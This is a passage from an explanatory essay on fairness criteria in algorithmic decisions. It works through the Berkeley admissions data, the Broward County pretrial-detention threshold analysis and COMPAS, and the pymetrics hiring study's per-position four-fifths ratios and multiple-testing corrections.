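The first term is the share of all male applicants who applied to the department and were admitted, or the same share for women, whichever is larger. The second term is the same calculation for rejected applicants. Bhadane and colleagues prove that data satisfy the inequality if and only if some hidden factor could have produced them without any direct effect of sex. The Berkeley data satisfy it easily, so the researchers call the question of fairness "undecidable" from these data.

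However, the Berkeley data could not have failed this test, whatever the departments had decided. The sum for a department can't exceed the share of men who applied there plus the share of women who did. The largest such total is 44%, for department C, where 12% of men and 32% of women applied. The inequality would hold even if all six departments had admitted every man and rejected every woman, because the men and women who applied to a department might be entirely different kinds of people. The result therefore shows how much an unrestricted hidden factor could explain, but not how plausible such a factor is. Few people would accept one as an excuse for rejecting every woman. But the actual gaps between men's and women's admission rates are mostly small, so a moderate difference in preparation could hide discrimination or imitate it, which makes Kruskal's objection a serious one.

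One way to define direct discrimination is to ask what would happen if women kept their choice of department but changed the sex on their application forms. If there is no hidden factor, the calculation with 555 and 557 women answers that question. But *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023) discusses the philosopher Lily Hu's argument that it is incoherent to imagine changing a person's race while holding everything else about the person fixed, because race shapes many of those other attributes. A similar argument applies to sex if being a woman affected which courses a student took and which departments seemed open to her. The calculation can still show whether a committee reacted to the sex on the form, which is one of several kinds of discrimination.

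### Who decides what is legitimate

The choice of factor can reverse a conclusion. Judea Pearl's UCLA lecture slides describe pay disputes in the 1970s in which comparing the salaries of equally qualified men and women could lead to the opposite conclusion from comparing the qualifications of equally paid men and women. Data alone can't settle which comparison is right. Kamiran and Žliobaitė (2013), in *Explainable and Non-explainable Discrimination in Classification*, leave the choice to the law or to experts in the field.

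Experts who also run the process have a conflict of interest. An admissions committee knows better than a judge whether a prerequisite is necessary, but it has a reason to defend its own prerequisites. It would make sense to let the decision-maker propose a factor but require that somebody independent hear the justification for it. European law comes close to this, since it requires a justification for a criterion that disadvantages a protected group.

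The law also rules out some factors. Sargeant and Magnusson explain that UK and EU courts treat an exact stand-in for a protected characteristic as the characteristic itself. British courts have treated pregnancy as a stand-in for sex, and also a state retirement age that differed between men and women. A factor can be unlawful even if it is accurate. Until 2012, European insurers could set different prices for men and women based on statistics, but the European Court of Justice ended the practice.

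In less obvious cases, an auditor can report the unexplained gap for several choices of factor, as Žliobaitė and colleagues did for the Adult data. Race explained almost none of the income gap between men and women, and age and working hours explained some of it. Relationship status explained a large part, but they considered it too close to gender. A court that saw only the result for relationship status might think most of the gap was justified.

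## Pretrial detention in Broward County: conditional parity as a constraint on risk scores

Bickel and colleagues used parity within departments to examine decisions that Berkeley had already made. Corbett-Davies and colleagues treated conditional parity as a requirement on future decisions. Their 2017 study used data on defendants awaiting trial in Broward County, Florida, whom a judge can detain or release. They estimated how much more violent crime released defendants would commit if judges had to satisfy a fairness criterion such as conditional parity without detaining more people.

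The study followed a dispute over COMPAS. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as risky about twice as often as white defendants. Its developers replied that the ratings predicted reoffending equally well for both groups. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found some support for this reply. Among defendants with a score of 7, police later re-arrested 61% of Black defendants and 60% of white defendants.

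### The data and the risk model

The researchers took 3,377 Black and white defendants from ProPublica's records. Each had either been arrested for a violent crime within two years of the COMPAS assessment or spent at least two years out of custody without such an arrest. The researchers used arrest for a violent crime as the outcome, as a proxy for the violent crime that detention would have prevented.

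Because COMPAS scores are coarse and were not designed for Broward County, the researchers trained their own model, a logistic regression on every recorded feature except race. It ranked a randomly chosen reoffender above a randomly chosen non-reoffender 75% of the time (a measure called the AUC), compared with 73% for COMPAS and 50% for random guessing. Adding race as a feature did not improve the model.

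Every rule in the comparison detained 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS rated as medium or high risk. For conditional parity, the researchers chose the number of prior convictions as the only legitimate factor and divided it into four strata: none, one or two, three or four, and five or more. They set the thresholds on a random 70% of the data, measured the results on the rest, and averaged over 100 splits.

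### One threshold, two or eight

Let $p(x)$ be the probability that a defendant with features $x$ will commit a violent crime if released, and let $c$ be the cost of detaining one person, measured in violent crimes. If $c$ is 0.25, detaining four people is worthwhile if it prevents one violent crime. The researchers define the "immediate utility" of a decision rule $d$ as the crime it prevents minus the cost of detention:

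$$u(d) = E[Y\,d(X)] - c\,E[d(X)] = E\big[d(X)\,(p(X) - c)\big].$$

Detaining a person adds $p(x) - c$ to the total, and this amount is positive exactly when the person's risk $p(x)$ is above $c$. Without a fairness constraint, the best rule therefore applies the same threshold $c$ to everyone, regardless of race.

Under statistical parity, the judge must detain the same share of each group. Whatever that share is, the judge prevents the most crime by detaining the riskiest people in each group, which means one threshold per group. If the shared detention rate rises slightly, the judge adds people who are just at their own group's threshold. The rate is therefore best when the average risk of these people equals $c$. With $w_a$ and $w_b$ as the groups' shares of all defendants, the thresholds satisfy

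$$w_a t_a + w_b t_b = c.$$

The same reasoning applies to conditional parity within each stratum, so the best rule has a threshold for every combination of group and stratum, which makes eight thresholds in Broward County. Local massaging, which changes decisions within strata, also produces conditional parity but is generally not optimal, because it keeps the number of people detained in each stratum fixed.

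The theorem covers a third criterion, predictive equality, which requires equal false positive rates across groups. A false positive here is a detained person who would not have committed a violent crime. The best rule again has one threshold per group, but the proof takes an extra step. Suppose a judge detains ten people with a 10% risk while releasing many people from the same group with a 40% risk. Releasing the ten removes nine expected false positives. Detaining someone with a 40% risk adds only 0.6, so the judge can detain fifteen of them instead without changing the group's false positive rate. Those fifteen detentions prevent six expected violent crimes, while the original ten prevented one. Any rule that doesn't use a single threshold within each group can be improved by such an exchange, so it can't be the best.

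These results also hold when the judge must detain a fixed number of people, as in the Broward estimates. The value of $c$ is then whatever produces that number.

### The estimated costs

| Constraint | Thresholds | Detainees who are low risk | Increase in violent crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Statistical parity | 2 | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 2 | 14% | 7% |
| Conditional parity on prior convictions | 8 | 10% | 4% |

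"Low risk" here means that the single-threshold rule would have released the person. Since the total number of detainees is fixed, an equal number of people above the single threshold go free.

The detention rates nearly reproduce the 17% figure for statistical parity. A single threshold detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Since the overall rate was 30%, about 55% of defendants must be Black. Parity requires raising the white rate to 30%, which means detaining another 12% of white defendants. They make up about 5.5% of all defendants, or 18% of everyone detained.

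The percentages for violent crime are easier to judge as numbers of people. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) puts the county's violent re-arrest rates at 21% for Black defendants and 12% for white defendants. Combined with the study's detention and false positive rates, these imply that about 210 of the 3,377 defendants would be released under a single threshold and then commit a violent crime. A 9% increase is about 19 more such defendants, and it results from replacing about 170 detainees with other defendants. Conditional parity would add eight or nine defendants who are released and commit a violent crime.

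Conditional parity requires fewer changes to detention decisions than statistical parity in these data because it lets the judge take prior arrests into account. Prior arrests strongly predict reoffending, and Black defendants were more likely to have them. Statistical parity requires the judge to cancel out the effect of that difference on detention rates, while conditional parity lets the judge detain more people with long records, provided that the rate for each length of record is the same for both groups. Among defendants with records of the same length, the remaining differences in risk between the groups are smaller.

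Conditional parity leaves much of the disparity in detention rates in place. Under conditional parity, 10% of detainees are low-risk, and these detainees make up 3% of all defendants. Even if all of them were white and each took the place of a Black defendant, about 35% of Black defendants and 25% of white defendants would be detained. The gap between the two rates would therefore still be at least about 10 percentage points, down from 22.

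In other settings, conditional parity could cause a greater loss than statistical parity. If a single threshold detained equal shares of two groups overall but unequal shares within the strata, only conditional parity would cause a loss. The 4% estimate also depends on the researchers' choice to stratify by prior convictions and on how they defined the strata.

### Ratios for detention and for release

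The single-threshold rule produces these rates:

| | Black defendants | White defendants | Ratio, Black to white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detained | 40% | 18% | 2.22 |
| Released | 60% | 82% | 0.73 |
| Detained, among those with no later violent arrest | 32% | 14% | 2.29 |
| Released, among those with no later violent arrest | 68% | 86% | 0.79 |

Release is the favorable outcome, so the ratio of release rates, 0.73, corresponds to a hiring ratio, and it falls below four-fifths. The ratio of detention rates is 2.22, or 0.45 with the lower rate as the numerator.

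Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest that raising the threshold would reduce wrongful detentions in every group. A higher threshold could also bring the release ratio above 0.8 while making the detention ratio worse, as with the pass and failure rates on tests.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) confuse the two ratios in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, a recent critique of the study. They report a disparate impact ratio of 0.48 for COMPAS, counting scores of 6 to 10 as high risk, and 0.38 for a logistic regression trained on the COMPAS data. They compare both figures with the 80% rule, which they describe as a test of beneficial outcomes. But they also say that Black defendants were 2.07 times as likely to be rated high risk, and 0.48 is 1 divided by 2.07, so their figure compares rates of the harmful rating. If the high-risk rates were 52% and 25%, the ratio of low-risk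 ratings would be 0.64, still below 0.8 but much closer to it.

### Infra-marginality

Even a large difference in detention rates does not prove that a judge held the groups to different standards. Groups with the same average risk can have very different shares of people above a threshold, as in the earlier comparison of groups with equal average scores.

Economists call this problem infra-marginality. Whether the judge applies one standard depends on what happens at the margin, to people whose risk is close to the threshold. Detention rates and false positive rates depend on everybody beyond the threshold, so they also reflect how risk is distributed within each group. (*Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a 2020 paper, uses the term more broadly, for the fact that a criterion can hold within strata and fail overall, or the reverse.)

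A higher false positive rate for one group doesn't necessarily mean that the model has poorer information about that group. In the Broward data, Corbett-Davies and Goel found an AUC of 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, so the model ranked both groups about equally well. They then deliberately worsened the predictions for Black defendants by merging high-risk and low-risk people and giving them all their average risk. The false positive rates became equal only when the AUC for Black defendants had dropped to 0.57, not much better than a coin toss, and the Black defendants in jail at that point were not the riskiest ones.

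A group's false positive rate can also fall when its treatment gets worse. Suppose 1,000 Black defendants would not commit a violent crime, and a judge detains 320 of them. Police then start arresting Black people for minor drug offences, which brings 1,000 more low-risk defendants to court, and the judge releases them all. The false positive rate falls from 32% to 16%, although nobody is better off and 1,000 more people have been arrested.

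Better predictions would help with part of the problem. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) measures how far decisions depart from a single threshold on true risk. It proves that, for well-behaved data, more accurate classifiers depart from that threshold less, within a margin. Perfect predictions would eliminate false positives, but the groups' detention rates would still differ by as much as their base rates for the outcome.

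Infra-marginality is a good reason not to infer a double standard from unequal rates, but a weaker reason to ignore the disparity. Under the single threshold, 32% of Black defendants with no later violent arrest would have been in jail, compared with 14% of white defendants with no such arrest, and applying the same threshold to everyone does not make detention less harmful to the people detained.

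### From no legitimate factor to every factor

Much of the disagreement about fairness in Broward County comes down to what a judge should hold constant when comparing groups. The formula for conditional statistical parity stays the same, but different choices of $L$ turn it into very different requirements:

| What $L$ contains | Resulting requirement |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Statistical parity |
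| Number of prior convictions | Equal detention rates for people with similar records |
| The true outcome | Equalized odds |
| The risk score | Satisfied by any single threshold on the score |
| Every feature the rule uses | No constraint, if the rule ignores race |

Equalized odds requires equal detention rates across groups, both among people who would commit a violent crime and among people who would not. Predictive equality requires only the second of these. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) derives both conditional statistical parity and equalized odds from a single framework based on people's utility. The two differ in practice because a judge knows a defendant's record and can set a threshold for each stratum, but does not know whether the defendant would commit a violent crime. Equalized odds can therefore constrain only a rule's average results, and satisfying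 it exactly may require deciding some cases by lottery.

Conditioning on the true outcome conflicts with statistical parity in a precise way. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, prove that a rule can satisfy both only if the outcome base rates are equal or the rule is no better than random selection. Let $\mathrm{TPR}$ be the selection rate among people with the outcome and $\mathrm{FPR}$ the rate among people without it, both equal across groups. Then

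$$r_a - r_b = (p_a - p_b)(\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}).$$

This is the earlier formula for two strata, with the outcome in place of the qualification. The gap is zero only if one of the bracketed factors is zero, and a rule with equal $\mathrm{TPR}$ and $\mathrm{FPR}$ selects people at the same rate whatever their outcome.

Their example is a bank that preselects mortgage applications. A third of 6,000 experienced workers and a tenth of 2,000 young workers would repay on time. If the bank selects 70% of those who would repay and 30% of those who wouldn't, it satisfies equalized odds but selects 43% of the experienced workers and 34% of the young ones, a ratio of 0.78. It could instead select 30% of each group, still including 70% of those who would repay, but it would then accept 10% of the experienced workers who wouldn't repay and 26% of the young ones, which violates equalized odds. Selecting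 30% of all applicants at random satisfies both equalized odds and equal selection rates, but it doesn't help the bank identify who will repay.

Bargh and colleagues, at the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, are concerned that Dutch guidance on risk profiling recommends checking statistical parity without mentioning error rates. They advise investigators to consider whether outcome base rates differ before relying on parity. This is sensible, though the conflict between parity and equal error rates is milder when the criteria need only hold approximately. With the Broward base rates of 21% for Black defendants and 12% for white ones, a rule that detained 60% of future violent offenders and 20% of everybody else in each group would detain 28% of Black defendants and 25% of white ones. The ratio of Black to white release rates would be 0.95.

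When the risk score is the legitimate factor, a single threshold seems fair because people with equal scores receive equal treatment, but its fairness depends on the quality of the score. In an example by Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 20% of Black and 20% of white defendants would reoffend. A malicious decision-maker uses prior arrests to give Black defendants risk scores of 10%, 20% or 40%, but ignores white defendants' records and scores them all at 20%. The scores are calibrated, yet a threshold of 30% detains the Black defendants with scores of 40% and no white defendants. Conditioning on prior arrests, but not on the score, would reveal the discrimination.

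Separate cut-offs can also apply a single standard. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women in Broward County with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5. A cut-off of 5 for men and 7 for women would hold both to roughly the same level of risk. For this reason, Wisconsin uses risk assessments designed separately for men and women.

### Re-arrest as a measure of crime

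The most serious objection to the estimates of the constraint's effects is that they count arrests instead of crimes. Heavier policing of minority neighbourhoods can mean that a Black offender is more likely to be arrested than a white one who commits the same crime. Suppose police arrest 80% of the Black defendants who commit a violent crime after release and 60% of the white defendants who do. A 25% threshold on the risk of arrest is then equivalent to a threshold on the risk of crime of 31% for Black defendants ($0.25/0.8$) and 42% for white defendants ($0.25/0.6$). The single threshold on arrest risk would therefore detain a Black defendant with a 35% risk of violent crime and release a white defendant with the same risk.

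Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledged the problem but thought it was smaller for violent crime than for minor offences. They cited Skeem and Lowenkamp's finding that the racial distribution of people arrested for violent offences matches reports from victims and from offenders themselves. Corbett-Davies and Goel also cite a study in which white offenders were somewhat more likely than Black offenders to be arrested for robbery and assault. They still consider such errors perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning.

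Cofone and Khern-am-nuai think that using arrests to measure crime undermines the idea of a cost of fairness. They enforced statistical parity on a model of the COMPAS data and found that its accuracy fell by 31% for Black defendants and 4.5% for everyone else. They argue that this need not be a real loss, because a model that is worse at predicting arrests may be no worse at predicting crime. COMPAS was built to predict any new offence, including minor ones, and the evidence of unequal policing is strong for drug offences. In one survey they cite, Black people accounted for 29% of drug arrests but an estimated 12.5% of drug users. They also dispute the view that arrests for violent crime are a reliable measure of it, partly because Black people are arrested for violent crimes at a much higher rate than white people but convicted at a lower one.

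Their argument is strong against a score trained on arrests of every kind but weaker against the 2017 estimates, which used only violent arrests. It also doesn't establish that parity is the right correction. With the invented arrest rates of 80% and 60%, the recorded base rates of 21% and 12% would correspond to true rates of 26% and 20%. Because a smaller difference would remain, enforcing equal detention rates would do more than correct the records. For the true rates to be equal, police would have to be 1.75 times as likely to arrest a Black violent offender as a white one. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite estimates above 2 for offences in general, but they also say that reliable data on who commits crimes do not exist. The true increase in violent crime could therefore be well below 9%, but nobody can say by how much.

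Their second argument is based on research into "model multiplicity", which finds that a prediction problem usually has many models of about equal accuracy, some with smaller disparities than others. This is compatible with the theorem, which proves that the best rule is unique but assumes that the true risk for each set of features is known. A court that has only estimates may well find another model that performs as well and detains fewer Black defendants, and it would make sense to look for one before accepting any loss of safety.

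### Prior convictions as the legitimate factor

Unequal policing affects a defendant's past record as well as future arrests. If half of Black offenders' crimes but only a third of white offenders' crimes led to a conviction, a Black defendant with two convictions would on average have committed four crimes, and a white defendant with the same record six. Conditional parity would then require equal detention rates for people who had behaved differently. Comparisons within strata would not reveal this disadvantage, just as they would not reveal that a Berkeley department had discouraged some applicants.

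Corbett-Davies and Goel address this problem for the risk model, but not for the choice of stratum. If the outcome is measured accurately, a model that includes race can learn to give less weight to a Black defendant's drug arrests. In the Broward data, adding race didn't improve the predictions, which suggests that prior convictions predicted violent arrests about equally well for both groups. This result is reassuring only if violent arrests are themselves a fair measure.

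Using race in this way is also legally risky. Corbett-Davies and colleagues expected US courts to apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, to any rule that released a Black defendant and detained an equally risky white one. Conditional parity carries the same risk, since six or eight thresholds that depend on race are no easier to defend than two.

### What immediate utility leaves out

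The theorem's definition of utility treats every violent crime as equally bad and every detention as equally harmful, and it leaves out long-term effects. Corbett-Davies and colleagues conceded that this can be too narrow. Jailing the only carer of young children does more harm than jailing someone without children. Lending more to minorities now might produce a better distribution of wealth later. A university choosing a class may care about the mix of students as well as each applicant's merits. In such cases, the best rule may not apply a single threshold to everyone, even without a parity constraint.

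Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that parity can hurt both groups. If the right threshold in Broward County is 25%, they calculate, statistical parity would require 31% for Black defendants and 16% for white ones. (The paper prints these the other way round, but its discussion makes the order clear.) Weighted by the groups' shares, the two thresholds average about 24%, close to the 25% that the formula requires. Under parity, white defendants would go to jail at levels of risk too low to justify it. Black communities would suffer more violent crime, since most victims know their attacker and most violent crime takes place within racial groups. This argument depends on detention being equally harmful for both groups. If jailing Black defendants does more harm to their communities, as the legal scholar Aziz Huq has suggested it might, a higher threshold for them could be right.

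*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) extends the argument beyond criminal justice. It shows that many formal fairness criteria typically lead to policies that are worse on every goal the decision-maker has. For example, a college that adopts one of these criteria can admit a class that is both less diverse and less well prepared than one it could have chosen by pursuing those goals directly. The paper also mentions an Idaho bill, which the legislature never passed, that would have required pretrial risk assessments to have equal error rates.

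Corbett-Davies and Goel want policymakers to state the costs openly and derive the thresholds from them. If the cost of detaining a single parent were 0.4 violent crimes instead of 0.25, a judge would detain single parents only if their risk was above 40%, and other defendants if it was above 25%. The thresholds would differ because detaining parents harms their children, not because of a target for how many parents should be in jail.

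## The pymetrics hiring data: pooled and per-position ratios

In hiring, the job itself is usually the least controversial legitimate factor, since few people expect a bank to recommend the same share of applicants for every role. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana, Creel and colleagues, May 2026) found that conditioning on the job can change the result of a four-fifths test. Its data cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. One company, pymetrics, screened all of the applications.

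Applicants to these positions play 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model gives every applicant a score from 0 to 1, and the study counts a score above 0.5 as "recommend". On average, 41.8% of applications are not recommended.

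### Two calculations on the same applications

The first calculation pools all the positions and divides each group's recommendation rate by the highest group's rate. The second calculates the same ratios separately for each position and counts the positions where a group's ratio is below 0.8 and the difference is statistically significant, which the study calls adverse impact.

| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
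|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled recommendation rate | 52.5% | 53.3% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Pooled ratio | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Positions with enough data | 772 | 883 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 136 (17.6%) | 75 (8.5%) | 46 (6.1%) | 17 (1.9%) |
| The same, corrected for multiple tests | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) | 6 (0.8%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to the corrected set | 25.9% | 14.7% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

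Every pooled ratio passes the four-fifths test comfortably, but about a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to positions that failed the test for Black applicants. This figure is a share of applications, although Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, describes it as a share of applicants. The share of Black applicants who applied to at least one such position was 30.7%. The corresponding share of Asian applicants was 18.5%.

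If Black applicants to these 82 positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most recommended group, 11,513 more of their 39,986 applications would have led to a recommendation, an average gap of 29 percentage points. For Asian applicants, the shortfall was 29,320 of 115,317 applications, or 25 points.

The study also reports an "aggregate impact ratio" of 0.839 for Black applicants and 0.870 for Asian applicants, which differs from the pooled ratio. White applicants have the highest pooled rate, so their pooled ratio would be 1, but their aggregate ratio is 0.962. The aggregate ratio must therefore average the ratios from individual positions, in some of which another group did better than White applicants. The study calls it a "microaverage across positions", which usually means that larger positions count for more, but doesn't give the weights.

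### Cancellation and dilution

At Berkeley, pooling produced a gap that was absent from most departments. It can also hide gaps, as in this invented example based on Stanford HAI's comparison of warehouse and finance jobs:

| Position | Group A recommended | Group B recommended | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 200 of 500 (40%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | 0.67 |
| Finance | 300 of 500 (60%) | 200 of 500 (40%) | 0.67 |
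| Both | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 1.00 |

Each position fails the four-fifths test for one of the groups, but the pooled ratio is 1. Each group has a ratio of 0.67 in one position and 1 in the other, so its average across positions is 0.83, below the pooled ratio.

A pooled ratio can also hide a gap at one position when no other position has a gap in the opposite direction. Suppose ten positions each have 100 applicants from each group. Nine have a recommendation rate of 60% for both groups, and the tenth has a rate of 60% for group A and 30% for group B. The pooled rates are 60% for group A and 57% for group B, a ratio of 0.95, while the ratio at the tenth position is 0.50.

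In an interview with the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Bana described opposite gaps as roughly the pattern in the data (Smith, 2026, *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*). The published counts fit dilution better. White applicants met the test for adverse impact in only four positions after correction, and they would have met it in many more if many positions had strongly favoured Black applicants over them. Smaller gaps in Black applicants' favour may still have offset some of the gaps against them. Raising Black applicants' rate in the 82 positions to that of the most recommended group would lift their pooled rate to about 60%, above the 58.3% for White applicants. Differences in where people applied could also explain part of that difference.

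### The four-fifths test within each job

A per-position ratio combines the report's two criteria. It compares only people who applied for the same job, as conditional statistical parity does, and divides their selection rates, as the disparate impact ratio does. With $J$ for the job, group $g$'s ratio in position $j$ is

$$R_{gj} = \frac{P(D = 1 \mid J = j, G = g)}{\max_h P(D = 1 \mid J = j, G = h)}.$$

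Conditional statistical parity requires every one of these ratios to be 1, whereas the four-fifths test accepts anything from 0.8 upwards.

Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan (2021), in *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons*, define a similar ratio for groups that combine several attributes, such as Black women. Their conditional statistical parity ratio compares the lowest selection rate with the highest among people who meet the legitimate conditions, written $L = 1$:

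$$\mathrm{CSPR} = \frac{\min_g P(D = 1 \mid L = 1, G = g)}{\max_g P(D = 1 \mid L = 1, G = g)}.$$

If a job's recommendation rates for four groups are 60%, 57%, 54% and 45%, this ratio is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. For a single job, it equals the lowest of the $R_{gj}$. An auditor could report the lowest value across all jobs to prevent pooling from hiding a job with a low ratio, but with hundreds of jobs, that value would probably come from a job with few applicants whose ratio was low by chance.

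Conditioning on the job can't show whether an employer discouraged some people from applying or whether the applicants were equally qualified. Conditioning on department had the same limits at Berkeley.

### Why small groups often fail by chance

Suppose a position has 30 applicants from each of two groups, and the model would recommend 50% of each group in the long run. The observed rates will vary around 50%, and the ratio of the first group's rate to the second's will be below 0.8 about 19% of the time. With 100 applicants per group this happens about 6% of the time, and with 300 about 0.3%.

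Dividing by the highest observed rate makes false alarms more common, because that rate is often high partly by chance, which lowers every other group's ratio. With four groups of 30 people and a true rate of 50% in each, a given group's ratio is below 0.8 about 35% of the time, and at least one of the four ratios is below 0.8 about 80% of the time.

The study's figures for combinations of race and sex may show the same effect. The pooled recommendation rates were 53.0% for Black women and 52.0% for Black men, close to the 52.5% for all Black applicants. Yet their aggregate ratios were 0.803 and 0.808, both lower than the 0.839 for all Black applicants. The numerators hardly changed, but each position now had up to eight main groups that could have the highest rate. Some of those higher rates may reflect real differences between subgroups, so chance may not explain the whole drop.

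### The z-test

To separate real gaps from luck, the researchers used a two-sample z-test. It divides the gap in rates by its standard error, the typical size of a gap that would arise by chance if the true rates were equal. If group $h$ has the highest rate and the two groups have $n_g$ and $n_h$ applicants, then

$$z = \frac{r_h - r_g}{\mathrm{SE}}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}^2 = r\,(1 - r)\,\frac{n_g + n_h}{n_g\,n_h},$$

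where $\mathrm{SE}$ is the standard error and $r$ is the recommendation rate for the two groups together. The gap counts as significant if $z$ is at least 1.96.

For example, rates of 60% and 40% give a ratio of 0.67. With 30 applicants per group, $z$ is 1.55, so the gap could easily be due to chance. With 300 per group, $z$ is 4.90, and chance is a very poor explanation.

The threshold of 1.96 is meant for comparing two groups chosen before anyone sees the results. If their true rates are equal, their observed rates will differ by enough to pass it, in either direction, about 5% of the time. But if the auditor looks at the results for four equally large groups with equal true rates and picks the one with the highest observed rate, the chance that at least one of the others is significantly below it is about 20%. The study's test doesn't adjust for this choice.

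### The Benjamini–Hochberg correction

Testing hundreds of positions also produces false alarms. Even with the comparison group fixed in advance, 772 fair positions would produce about 19 significant shortfalls for Black applicants by chance. The researchers therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false alarms, on average, to at most 5% of the significant results.

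The correction uses p-values. A position's p-value is the chance of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the true rates were equal. The auditor sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \leq \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05.$$

The first $k$ results then count as significant. Suppose five positions have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.045 and 0.30, and the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The third p-value is within its limit but the fourth and fifth are not, so the first three positions count as significant. Without the correction, the fourth would count too, because 0.045 is below 0.05.

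In the pymetrics data, correcting for the number of positions tested reduced the number with adverse impact on Black applicants from 136 to 82. The corrected number is better for judging how widespread the problem is. But a regulator investigating one employer's position for reasons unrelated to this analysis would not need to correct for hundreds of other positions, and the researchers note that the uncorrected results may be equally relevant to enforcement.

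The correction doesn't remove the bias from choosing the highest group, but the results for Hispanic applicants suggest that this bias explains little of the finding. Hispanic applicants submitted about 133,000 applications and Black applicants submitted 155,000, and the researchers tested a similar number of positions for each group. If chance and the choice of comparison group were producing most of the 82 results, Hispanic applicants should have had a similar number, but they had six.

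### Fine strata and statistical power

The same precautions cause the test to miss real gaps. Suppose a model's true recommendation rates are 60% and 42%, a ratio of 0.70. With 300 applicants per group, the combined test of ratio and significance detects adverse impact about 95% of the time. With 30 per group, the detection rate falls to about 29%, because the observed gap must be at least about 27 percentage points to be significant.

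This helps explain why 10.6% of positions account for 25.9% of Black applicants' applications. On average, the 82 positions received 488 applications from Black candidates, and the other 690 received at most 166. Larger positions may have had larger gaps, but their gaps were also easier to detect. Some of the 690 positions probably disadvantage Black applicants too, but there isn't enough data to prove it. The study left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race.

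An auditor can merge strata to gain statistical power, but this can hide gaps again. When the researchers grouped positions by occupation, only architecture and engineering had aggregate ratios below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants. In management, the aggregate ratio for Black applicants was 0.87, although five of the 34 positions had adverse impact after correction.

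Merging positions that share a model and a role makes more sense. If ten branches of a bank each have 30 applicants per group for the same job, testing them together gives the power of 300 per group. This is safe only if the branches attract similar applicants, which the auditor can check by seeing whether their gaps favor the same group. The federal guidelines allow evidence from similar circumstances elsewhere, which is a reason to combine small positions, but not to let them dilute a large one that has enough data of its own.

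The 1,746 positions shared only 555 models, so one faulty model could account for several of the 82 positions.

### Missing data, job relevance and recommendations

About 60% of applicants had no recorded race. The researchers expect that they underestimated the total harm as a result, since they could not count affected people whose race was unknown or test positions with too little data. This is reasonable for the number of people affected, but the missing data could make the ratios either too high or too low. For example, if successful Black applicants were less likely to report their race than unsuccessful ones, the recorded ratio would be too low.

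The missing data may be less of a problem within the tested positions than the overall figure suggests. Employers decided whether pymetrics could ask about race, and the company told earlier auditors that over 75% of players completed its optional demographic survey. Much of the missing data may therefore come from employers that did not allow the question.

The study applies a US standard to a worldwide set of applicants. 16% of applicants were recorded as living in the United States, which is about 35% of those whose country was known, and the most common city was London. A position that fails the four-fifths test in these data may not be subject to US law.

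The researchers also did not test whether the scores predict job performance. They had no independent measure of applicants' quality and could not tell whether an equally useful model with less adverse impact was available. Some employers might therefore be able to justify their low ratios. Bana told Smith that the study has no causal evidence, but guessed that behaviour in the games is a stand-in for race. One game measures tolerance for risk by having players inflate balloons, and Bana suggested that poverty may affect how people approach risk. Bana also pointed out that the models learn from employers' current staff, who may not be very diverse.

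The study treats "do not recommend" as a rejection. This is plausible because positions averaged 2,404 applications each and managers are unlikely to read them all, but the researchers did not see the final hiring decisions. Some clients also divided recommended applicants into "recommend" and "highly recommend". If they interviewed only the top tier, the effective cut-off was higher than 0.5, and the ratios could have been lower than the study reports.

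Ratios for separate positions also can't show whether the same people keep being rejected, which could happen even if every ratio were 1. The company reused applicants' game results for up to 330 days, and 10% of people who applied to four positions were recommended for none of them. If the four decisions were independent and each rejected 41.8% of applicants, only about 3% would have been rejected every time.

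### Earlier audits and the response

Researchers at pymetrics had previously reported an average ratio of 0.93 for Black relative to White candidates across 52 models used in 2019 and 2020. They calculated a ratio for each model and then averaged the ratios, rather than pooling all the decisions. But the average hid variation between models, whose ratios had a standard deviation of 0.10. If the ratios were roughly normally distributed, about one in ten models would have been below 0.8.

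An outside audit in 2020 also reached a favourable conclusion. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues examined the company's source code, documentation and sample data for *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*. The company paid for the work through a grant to Northeastern University before the auditors delivered their findings, and the auditors kept the right to publish unfavourable results. They confirmed that the code tested models against the four-fifths rule before release and did not use race or sex to train them. They also tried and failed to get a biased model past the test by supplying manipulated data.

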